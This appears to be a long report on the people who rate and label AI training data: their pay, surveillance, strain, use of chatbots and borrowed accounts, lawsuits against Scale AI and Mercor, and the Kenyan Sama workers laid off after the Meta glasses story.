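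Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will choose unconditionally validating answers more often the longer they have worked with disturbing material. Testing this would require companies' private records of individual raters. Their other four predictions concern finished models, which outsiders can examine. For instance, they expect the comforting style to be strongest when users describe trauma or loneliness, and models trained with different groups of raters to differ most on those subjects.

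The audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure features such as how early reassurance appears and how much advice follows it. A positive result would still have several possible explanations. For example, a company may want its chatbot to sound warm.

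The planned pilot cannot separate these explanations. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available model whose developers used GPT-4o, another language model, to rate the newly generated comparisons. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether tired people changed the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say researchers would need rater records or controlled experiments to show that.

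### Experiments on preference ratings

People's preferences vary even without unusual strain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. A study of strain would have to separate the effect of strain from this variation.

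Inconsistent raters can also change the overall result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing any raters will reverse some close votes, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction. They suggest that time pressure encourages snap judgements, though they did not vary the time available.

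Slower ratings are not always better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to follow what raters read. Raters agreed more when they reread an answer but less when they took a long time, perhaps because difficult pairs of answers take longer to rate and also divide opinion.

Some fast raters may be competent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each. The fastest rater, a professional reader, spent a median of 108 seconds on a pair. Reading both stories in that time would require more than 550 words a minute, with no time left for scoring. The researchers found that this person's ratings did not skew the overall results. But this rater chose their own pace, unlike workers who have a daily target such as Sama's.

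There is better experimental evidence that circumstances unrelated to an answer's content can change votes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examines compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Because of random assignment built into the site, some answers appeared all at once while others appeared gradually. Those that appeared all at once were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote. The voters were not paid raters, and the experiment did not concern fatigue, but it shows that a recorded preference can depend heavily on something the developer never meant to measure.

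Experiments on other kinds of judgement offer some indirect evidence about haste. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material better than people who were short of time. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to answer within four seconds relied less on the rule's wording than those who had to wait 15 seconds. Hurried raters might likewise follow guidelines less literally, although an experimental rule is much simpler than a 43-page clothing guide.

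*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports tracking the quality of 15 professional raters' preference judgements over long sessions. However, it mainly compared three rating forms, with only five people using each, so it offers little guidance on how long a shift should be.

### Experiments on simpler labelling

The effect of haste is easier to measure when a label has a known correct answer. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 30 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, into three groups. Each worker identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs, which disappeared after a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds. Workers then had unlimited time to choose a label.

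| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the picture | Photographs on which three sampled workers reached consensus | Accuracy of those consensus labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% | 161 | 99.6% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% | 212 | 99.95% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% | 203 | 100% |

Extra time helped only up to a point. Some workers in the slowest group complained about the wait, and Lim and colleagues suggest that boredom may have lowered their accuracy.

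Combining several workers' labels repaired most of the damage from haste, but only for photographs that the workers agreed on. A developer can send the remaining photographs to people with more time. The same method is riskier with preferences, because the cases it sets aside may be the ones where people hold different views.

The effect of fatigue is harder to isolate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where one is perfect and zero is chance. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they were paying less attention.

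The students also became faster, but speed did not predict disagreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so tiredness is a reasonable explanation for the decline. The students may also have sometimes sat together and compared notes early on, against the project's rules, which would have inflated the early agreement.

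A worker's accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses an image-labelling dataset in which people were 94.9 per cent accurate on average. One worker was nearly perfect for most of the session, became less accurate in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker as an example of such changes, so the case does not show how common they are.

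Researchers have tested the effect of pay less directly. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot without a bonus for correct answers and another with a small one. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the task was answering mathematics questions. None of these experiments compares a piece rate with an hourly wage for the same rating job. The earlier pay formula shows that extra care can cost a pieceworker money, but not how often workers take less care as a result.

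### Workers who ask a chatbot

A worker can also save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better, and the developer then records the chatbot's choice as a person's. Estimates of how often workers do this vary widely between platforms and tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used language models for a summarising task.

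Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same short survey about drones to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They suspected chatbot use when people repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using a chatbot. This applied to 8 per cent of Prolific workers and 83.7 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

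Across the surveys, suspected chatbot users gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether chatbots had chosen these answers or people had clicked carelessly. Preventing workers from pasting text seemed to reduce chatbot use on Mechanical Turk, but 29.4 per cent of the workers who could not paste gave poor or irrelevant answers.

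Saving time may not be the main motive. Doubling the survey's length on Prolific did not increase suspected use, and suspected users tended to take longer than others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed chatbot use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Although 68 per cent of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions. Nearly two thirds of those came from 21 people.

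About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's chatbot detector examined only free text. Researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the visible instructions had banned AI. The study covered workers in Britain, Canada and the United States and did not record their use of other chatbots, so its 1 per cent figure is not an estimate for Remotasks or Outlier. The study does show that a developer cannot assume a click came from a person's own judgement.

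### The trade in verified accounts

Even when a person makes the choice, the developer may be wrong about who that person is. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a market in accounts for Scale AI's Outlier platform and similar sites. Outlier's pay rates vary by country, so an account from a richer country is valuable to someone elsewhere.

A reporter using the name Bartolome joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people that offered borrowed accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number, whom the reporters call Felix, asked for the reporter's Spanish address and phone number to open an Outlier account. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. He claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day. The reporter ended the experiment when Outlier asked for photo identification.

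Some sellers were thieves. Another man offered Bartolome an account for $70, took the money and a further $30, then demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

The reporters also advertised for people to work on an existing account for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them, including one who said the owner of a Canadian account paid him half. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the closure of Remotasks in Kenya may explain why so many experienced workers there were looking for accounts. Sharing an account could be attractive even after the owner's cut. One seller claimed an account paid $35 an hour, and 40 per cent of that would be $14, far more than Remotasks had been paying in Kenya by early 2023.

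Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts, deactivating them where necessary. One Kenyan who said he managed a team of workers complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch's investigation shows that people offer and seek these accounts, but not what share of Outlier's work comes from them.

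If a worker in Kenya used an account registered in Spain, the worker's opinions would be recorded as Spanish. Suppose a developer asks 100 accounts registered in Spain whether a joke is offensive, and Kenyans secretly use 20 of them. If 30 per cent of the people in Spain and 60 per cent of the Kenyans say yes, the developer will record that 36 per cent of its Spanish raters found the joke offensive and that no Kenyans took part.

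The record is even worse if one person controls all 20 accounts, because that person's opinion counts 20 times. The accounts also appear to agree perfectly, so a check of inter-rater agreement might make them look unusually reliable.

The damage from a borrowed account depends on what the developer wants from its raters. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is equally useful whether it comes from Nairobi or Madrid. A false location matters much more when raters supply evidence about a community's views, and it would undermine any claim that a panel had authority because it represented the public. Workers using borrowed accounts also can't easily object to a rule or a rejected task, because doing so could expose the arrangement and end their income.

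### How well the evidence supports each effect

| Possible effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Very short viewing times reduce the accuracy of image labels | Shown in an experiment |
| The way an answer appears on screen changes preference votes | Shown among visitors to a public website |
| Some workers use chatbots for choices and ratings | Shown on Prolific, but not measured on Remotasks or Outlier |
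| People offer and seek other people's verified accounts | Shown by AlgorithmWatch, though the effect on any developer's data is unknown |
| Preference raters suffer sustained psychological strain | Inferred mainly from content moderation and safety labelling |
| Haste or fatigue makes preference ratings worse | Inferred from simpler labelling and other kinds of judgement |
| Strained raters prefer comforting answers and models learn this preference | Conjecture |

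### Bad data and bad treatment

Bad working conditions may spoil data and may wrong workers, but either claim could be true without the other. The Sama employee who had recurring visions after reading about child abuse may have labelled every passage correctly, but that would not make his injury acceptable. Xu and Malkin paid everyone at a rate of $15 an hour, including people they suspected of using chatbots, yet most of the data they collected on Mechanical Turk was doubtful.

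Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present data quality as a reason to improve working conditions in addition to the ethical ones. This argument may well persuade a manager who regards labelling as an engineering cost. But a developer that cared only about the data could respond in ways that leave workers worse off. It might buy three hurried labels instead of one careful label if they were as accurate and cost less, or dismiss raters whose choices begin to change after weeks of disturbing material.

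The audit protocol examines what models write and does not ask raters about their work. Raters could often tell a developer that they had stopped reading carefully, or that a long run of prompts about suicide had affected their choices, but those who are paid only for accepted tasks have good reason to keep quiet.

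## Professional raters: higher pay on Outlier, Mercor and Google's contracts

Since 2024, AI developers have bought more of their training data from graduates and professionals, many of whom earn far more than the labellers in Nairobi did. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had turned to Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. If low pay were the main reason data workers have so little say, these better-paid workers should have much more.

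Dzieza (2026) described the change in a second investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, for which he interviewed more than 30 workers. Training on raters' grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Developers wanted similar tests for finance, law and advertising copy, and began paying professionals to write them.

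### Who does the work and what it pays

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, and its platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Neither total shows how many people have work in a given week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

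Pay varies widely. The Outlier rates below are the highest it advertised. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) takes them from an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale. Dzieza's interviewees supplied the Mercor rates. The figure for Google's raters comes from the Guardian's September 2025 investigation, which Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises.

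| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| US physicians on Outlier | Up to $180 |
| Swahili work in Tanzania on Outlier | Up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines on Outlier | Up to $7.50 |
| Copywriting for Mercor | From $45 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Mercor | $21, later $16 |
| Rating for Google through GlobalLogic in the US | $16 to $21 |

The physicians and the Tagalog speakers seem to do different work, because the physicians' tasks include designing complex cardiac cases, although Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* describes the work as the same. The 24-fold pay gap reflects both the profession and the country. Some specialists earn even more, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

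But an hourly rate is a poor guide to monthly income. Moneywise cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $470 a week each, or about ten hours' work at $45 an hour. This average is rough because the two figures may come from different months, and some people earn much more. A playwright told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month. But Futurism reports a study, led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, in which about 86 per cent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills the previous year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance.

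Mercor seems to pass on a much larger share of its clients' money than Sama did. It reported monthly revenue of $83.3 million in early 2026, according to Gazetteer SF. Payments of $2 million a day would be about 72 per cent of that, or just over half if Mercor paid out only on working days. Sama's labellers took home between 11 and 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid for their time.

### How a rubric works

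Much of the new work is writing rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular request must contain, usually with points for each item. A person or another language model checks an answer against the list, and the total can be used to guide training. Workers may also write the ideal answer, or explain step by step how to reach it.

This invented rubric is the kind a doctor might write for the parent's question about how to bring down a child's fever. The two answers are the long and short ones from the earlier example, with some details added.

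| Criterion | Points | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent medical help | 5 | Yes | No |
| Tells the parent to follow the dose on the label | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says what to do first in the opening sentence | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests aspirin | −5 | No | No |
| Total out of 10 | | 8 | 5 |

The longer answer wins, as it did when raters compared the two, but the rubric also records what the shorter one did better. Unlike a choice between the two drafts, this score could teach a model to write a better answer than either, with the urgent advice first and the warning about young babies after it.

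The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the doctor gave the opening sentence six points instead of two, the shorter answer would win nine to eight. A rubric writer can therefore have considerably more influence over an answer than someone who only picks the better of two. The writer also has a stronger claim to attention, because a doctor who knows which symptoms are dangerous supplies evidence in Coyne's sense.

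This influence still depends on other people's decisions. Dzieza found that some workers write rubrics and others grade them, so a reviewer could remove the opening-sentence criterion without the doctor knowing. The client decides which subjects need rubrics and what a rubric should look like. Sometimes it wants them only for requests that its model cannot yet handle, which workers call "stumpers". One linguist had written three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when the model began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. Soon he was lucky to finish one a week, and the project ended. His expertise may well have changed the model in a way that made him easier to do without. When Dzieza interviewed him, he had been out of work for five months.

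### Mercor's disappearing projects

One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, had lost her content-marketing work to AI. Mercor interviewed her using an AI system called Melvin, then hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for a company that managers called only "the client". The pay was very good and she enjoyed the work. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to make the model fail, with no extra time to do so.

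Nearly every worker told Dzieza that demands rose while time and pay fell as a project went on. People in the industry gave him a plausible reason. A developer asks for a batch of data, tests its effect on the model and then changes the instructions. If the new instructions make each task slower, the supplier's original price no longer covers the cost, so it cuts pay or tells workers to hurry, even though they had no part in changing the instructions.

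Mercor timed this work to the second with a program called Insightful, and workers could lose pay for time the program classed as unproductive. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task, and by the next day they were gone from the project. He began switching the timer off while he read the instructions, and finished slow tasks without pay. A retail expert whose target fell from eight hours a task to three and a half asked two chatbots for help, which Mercor forbids. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch people using AI. Both aims are reasonable, but the shorter target encouraged the retail expert to cheat.

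Confidentiality made it hard to protest. One Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their job only in general terms, such as improving models for "a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down, because raters who can't prove what they have done can't demand what they are worth. Confidentiality also prevents a lawyer who finds a dangerous mistake in a rubric from telling anyone outside the project.

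Mercor offered some things that Remotasks had not. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, criticised Scale AI's treatment of workers, and people who joined Mercor early could ask human supervisors questions. The answers were not always useful. Chris once asked for guidance and received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". Anthropic had also given its early raters the freedom to use their own judgement, but Chris believed that he would be fired if his turned out to be wrong.

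In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Days later it invited them to do the same job under a new name, Nova, for $16. A supervisor acknowledged that this was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Mercor had also deleted the support channel and the general chat room, and had blocked workers from messaging one another. When workers complained on Mercor's Reddit page, the company's moderators deleted their posts, so the workers set up two pages of their own.

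Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", especially as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That fairly answers some of the complaints, since nobody had promised Katya a career, but it doesn't explain why contractors on a short project should lose the means to ask for help or talk to each other.

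### Outlier's unpaid hours

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. John, who was about to start a doctorate in literature in Britain, rated chatbot answers for $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. By the formula used earlier for Remotasks, his real pay was $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage. Other Outlier workers estimated their real hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. People who had better luck with projects may have earned more.

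Tasks were timed. When the time ran out, workers could abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they received nothing if they overran again. An American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two errors. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, or tell whether it existed, and faced getting no pay.

Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about unpaid work. According to Infobae, Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, so this power remained even as qualifications and advertised pay rose.

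In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleged that up to 19 trackers followed Outlier's workers and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. According to The Straits Times, Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the research collective DiPLab, said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task without sleep. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints none received an answer.

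Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement reported in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said it used standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, that workers switched on the screen recording themselves on projects that used it, and that they knew the rate before accepting a task. Regulators will have to decide whether switching on the recording was valid consent. The rate also doesn't show how much unpaid time a task will involve.

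### Google's contracted raters

Google buys much of its rating work from outside companies. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, though the number is not public. One contractor, GlobalLogic, hired thousands of US raters for Google's AI. They earned more than most data workers in Africa, but told the Guardian that deadlines were tight and guidelines changed rapidly. One rater, quoted by Futurism, said of the work, "We had no idea where it was going."

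Complaints about time and expertise go back to Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* described guidelines that told raters to rely on what they knew or on a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked raters to judge advice on the dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, so a rater who researched the dose carefully would have been doing more than Google asked.

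Android Authority later discussed a TechCrunch report that GlobalLogic reviewers were judging Gemini's answers on subjects outside their expertise. Google defended this by saying it wanted feedback on a wide range of qualities. That is partly reasonable, because someone who knows no pharmacology can still judge whether an answer about a drug is clear. But the developer then has to keep ratings of clarity separate from judgements about whether the recommended dose is safe.

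Google's raters also included people who had hoped to influence its standards. Dr Harbin, who wrote prompts for Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that her goal had been "to create more ethical guidelines" for the technology. She compared the actual job to marking a schoolchild's plagiarised essay. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers told the newspaper that the company did not treat them as respected professionals. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation.

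### The US lawsuits

Most of these workers are independent contractors, so US employers owe them no minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Several lawsuits claim this classification is wrong. The most advanced is Steve McKinney's, filed against Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025), he said Outlier had promised him $25 an hour and paid only a fraction of it. He also alleged that people abruptly lost access to Slack after questioning their pay there.

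California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains why the second condition is a problem for Scale, whose business is producing training data. The law firm seeks clients with such claims, but its account of the test is sound.

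Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying that they had broken the law. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million, which would leave about $8.3 million for workers before other costs. The court gave preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether Scale's raters were employees.

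Mercor faces similar claims. In *White v. Mercor*, an ongoing case in Texas, the plaintiffs say the company calls its lawyers, doctors and engineers contractors but sets their pay rates, controls their hours and watches their screens. Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor in the six months before his article. In one, a man alleges that he accepted a project without knowing he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that Mercor might have deactivated him if he had dropped the project.

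PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven more suits after a data breach at Mercor. Some plaintiffs say their computers were monitored and that Mercor shared the resulting data with clients. Mercor strongly disputed the claims and called them speculative. Other companies have been sued too. In May 2025 a worker accused Surge AI of unpaid training and nearly impossible time limits, and Morse's *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (2026) reports a July 2026 case on behalf of thousands of students and others.

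Employee status would help with pay, and it could help workers gain a voice, because the federal law that protects people who organise a union does not cover independent contractors. But it would not solve every problem. Chloe Agape did similar work for Scale as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports her allegations that Scale's software did not count time spent in meetings and on calls, and that she had no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. Scale said it would "vigorously defend" itself and that feedback from contributors was overwhelmingly positive. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company on the day she sued.

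### What NVIDIA disclosed about its raters

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge how their suppliers treat raters. NVIDIA, the chip company, published more than most when it released a set of 40,476 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) names the two suppliers, prints the guidelines and lists the raters' locations. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied raters for general questions, science and programming, and Translated, a language-services company, supplied them for 13 languages other than English. The specialists needed a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in the language.

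The disclosures about the two suppliers differ in what they promise:

| Subject | Translated | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage, on time and for all completed work | "Fair and competitive", based on the project, skills and local living costs |
| Complaints | A human representative | Support teams, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline |
| Disputed decisions | Documented appeals against bad reviews, ratings and disciplinary action | Trained specialists review pay disputes |
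| Contracts | Clear language, with no waiver of legal recourse | Nothing stated |

An appeals process like Translated's might have helped the Remotasks workers after reviewers cut their pay. Wang and colleagues do not mention a minimum wage, payment for all completed work or any appeal against a bad rating at Scale, though this doesn't prove that Scale lacked an appeals process. Their description of Scale closely resembles the account the company gave The Washington Post two years earlier, which workers disputed. Neither column includes an actual wage, the number of successful complaints or whether raters could challenge the guidelines.

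The guidelines limited what even a specialist could change. Raters had to flag any request for medical advice and move on, so nobody would have compared answers to the fever question. For other questions, raters could choose "Neither response is valid", an option that many rating forms lack. If even one rater chose it, NVIDIA removed the whole item. This kept a bad comparison out of the data but did not teach the model what a better answer would have been.

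NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each item, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It kept the three that agreed most closely and averaged them. Suppose five programmers give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The average of all five is zero, a tie, but NVIDIA would discard the last two and record a 2, meaning the second answer is better. If even the closest three ratings were more than two points apart, it dropped the item as too subjective or carelessly rated.

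This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it contributes to the high agreement they report (0.89, where 1 is perfect). But it also removes a specialist who has noticed something the others missed. The two dissenting programmers might have found a security flaw. They could have described it in the sentence or two each rater had to write to justify the choice, but the filter used only the numbers.

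Suppliers may influence ratings in ways their clients can't see. Scale's raters tended to choose clear preferences, whereas Translated's more often chose slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to be decisive, or that the questions in other languages were easier. Although NVIDIA had written the guidelines and paid for the ratings, its researchers still had to guess how a supplier had taught raters to apply the guidelines.

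### What higher pay changes

Better-paid raters can put more of their knowledge into the data. A doctor's rubric can correct a model in ways that a choice between two answers cannot, and a developer that pays for expertise has a reason to use it. Some of these raters can also afford to turn down a project or spend time on an objection. McKinney's case shows another advantage, since raters in California could challenge a local company in their own state's courts. The settlement does not cover the Kenyans who lost access to Remotasks.

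But workers' power to refuse work depends more on steady income than on a high hourly rate. When Mercor offered Katya the video job at $16 an hour, she decided the money wasn't worth it and applied to work in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours. Then she saw on her phone that one of her better-paid projects had resumed. A good rate can make people more anxious to stay available, particularly if they have lost their previous career and a message at seven in the evening may be their only chance of work that week.

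Higher pay did little to remove the other limits. Mercor's professionals often did not know the client, could not discuss the work freely, and had no assurance of an answer when they questioned an instruction. Paying $45 or $180 an hour does not prevent a company from granting these things, and Translated's appeals suggest that some of them are practical on a large scale. Suppliers and developers have found pay easier to discuss. At a 2024 meeting organised by Fairwork and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve, as Cook reports. No workers were present when the discussion turned to representation.

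## How Kenyan data workers have tried to be heard: the press, unions, courts and the ILO

Some Kenyan data workers have taken their complaints to journalists, judges and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. They have also formed their own organisations. In 2026 the press had the fastest effect. In February two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported what Sama's employees in Nairobi saw in recordings from Meta's camera glasses. By the end of April Sama had made more than 1,000 people redundant, and in November it was closing down.

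### The recordings from Meta's glasses

Meta had Sama's employees label recordings made by people around the world with its AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) summarises a Swedish investigation of this work, to which the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa contributed. Workers said they had to watch people in the bathroom and in other intimate moments, and that they saw bank card details and heard conversations about crime.

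Two people who lost their jobs have since described what happened inside the company. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed one woman, identified as Grace, who had worked for Sama for over a decade. She said that around midnight on the day the story came out, Meta cleared the queues and no more tasks arrived. She said a search for the source followed, along with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". She did not specify whether the threat came from Sama or Meta.

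The second worker, whom Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta* calls Kamau, confirmed that the project included intimate recordings but thought the coverage was exaggerated. He said the trouble had started earlier, when Sama told staff that their yearly contracts would become agreements of one or two months from 2026, and that Sama let many contracts lapse from January. If he is right, Sama was already moving away from the longer contracts it had promised Fairwork, and some people would have lost their jobs even if the press had published nothing. Kamau believed that one or more former workers had talked to the press, and people whose contracts had lapsed had less to lose by doing so.

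The evidence is stronger for some of these events than for others:

| Event | Evidence | The companies' account |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's employees saw intimate recordings | Workers' testimony to the Swedish newspapers, partly confirmed by Kamau | Meta: photos and videos are private to users, and people review them only with users' consent |
| Meta emptied the task queues on the night of the story | Grace's account, though Meta did suspend the work after the story | No reply to Arends from either company |
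| Someone threatened whoever had talked to the press | Grace's account | No reply to Arends from either company |
| Sama made 1,108 people redundant | Sama's notice of 16 April | Sama: Meta had ended a major contract, and talks to save the jobs failed |
| Meta left because of the story | Grace's account of what staff were told, and the timing | Meta: Sama did not meet its standards |

Meta's statement comes from LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting. Sama's statement comes from TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026), which quotes Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, as saying that "client programmes evolve". Meta's explanation and Grace's could both be true, because Meta may have considered a leak about its users' recordings a failure to meet its standards.

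The Oversight Lab, which supports the workers, said they had received six days' notice and were considering legal action. Six days from 16 April is 22 April, the day Kamau says his job ended. Sama said it had followed the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act, and it offered counselling. Grace did not trust the counsellors because she had seen them having lunch with senior managers.

She had been earning 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230, close to Sama's minimum salary after ten years of service. Kamau earned 34,327 shillings including a bonus, nearly five times what he had made as a security guard. The pay had allowed him to move into his own home. He said many of his former colleagues were now moving back in with their parents.

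The story brought the workers' evidence to people with power over the product. On 31 March Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into the glasses, and according to HapaKenya more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting it. A suggestion box at Sama could not have achieved as much in a few weeks. But the few people who spoke could not know how Meta would react, and most of the 1,108 workers had no part in the decision to speak.

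### Complaints that reach nobody in charge

Grace would have found it hard to raise her complaint inside the company. She recorded her attendance in Sama's software, while Meta's own system tracked her breaks and productivity. "Everything was on their software, everything was on their apps," she said of Meta. Sama employed her, but the recordings and tools came from Meta. Meta could have changed the rules to let annotators skip a recording of someone in a bathroom, for example, but it had no contract with Grace and so no obvious duty to reply if she suggested it.

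In the March 2026 report for SOMO, Silva found this problem across the industry. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have answered that the supplier is the employer. Yet the large developers influence working conditions at the suppliers through the prices they pay, the deadlines they set and the contracts they move between suppliers. A supplier can therefore tell its workers, often truthfully, that the client made the decision, while the client tells them to speak to their employer.

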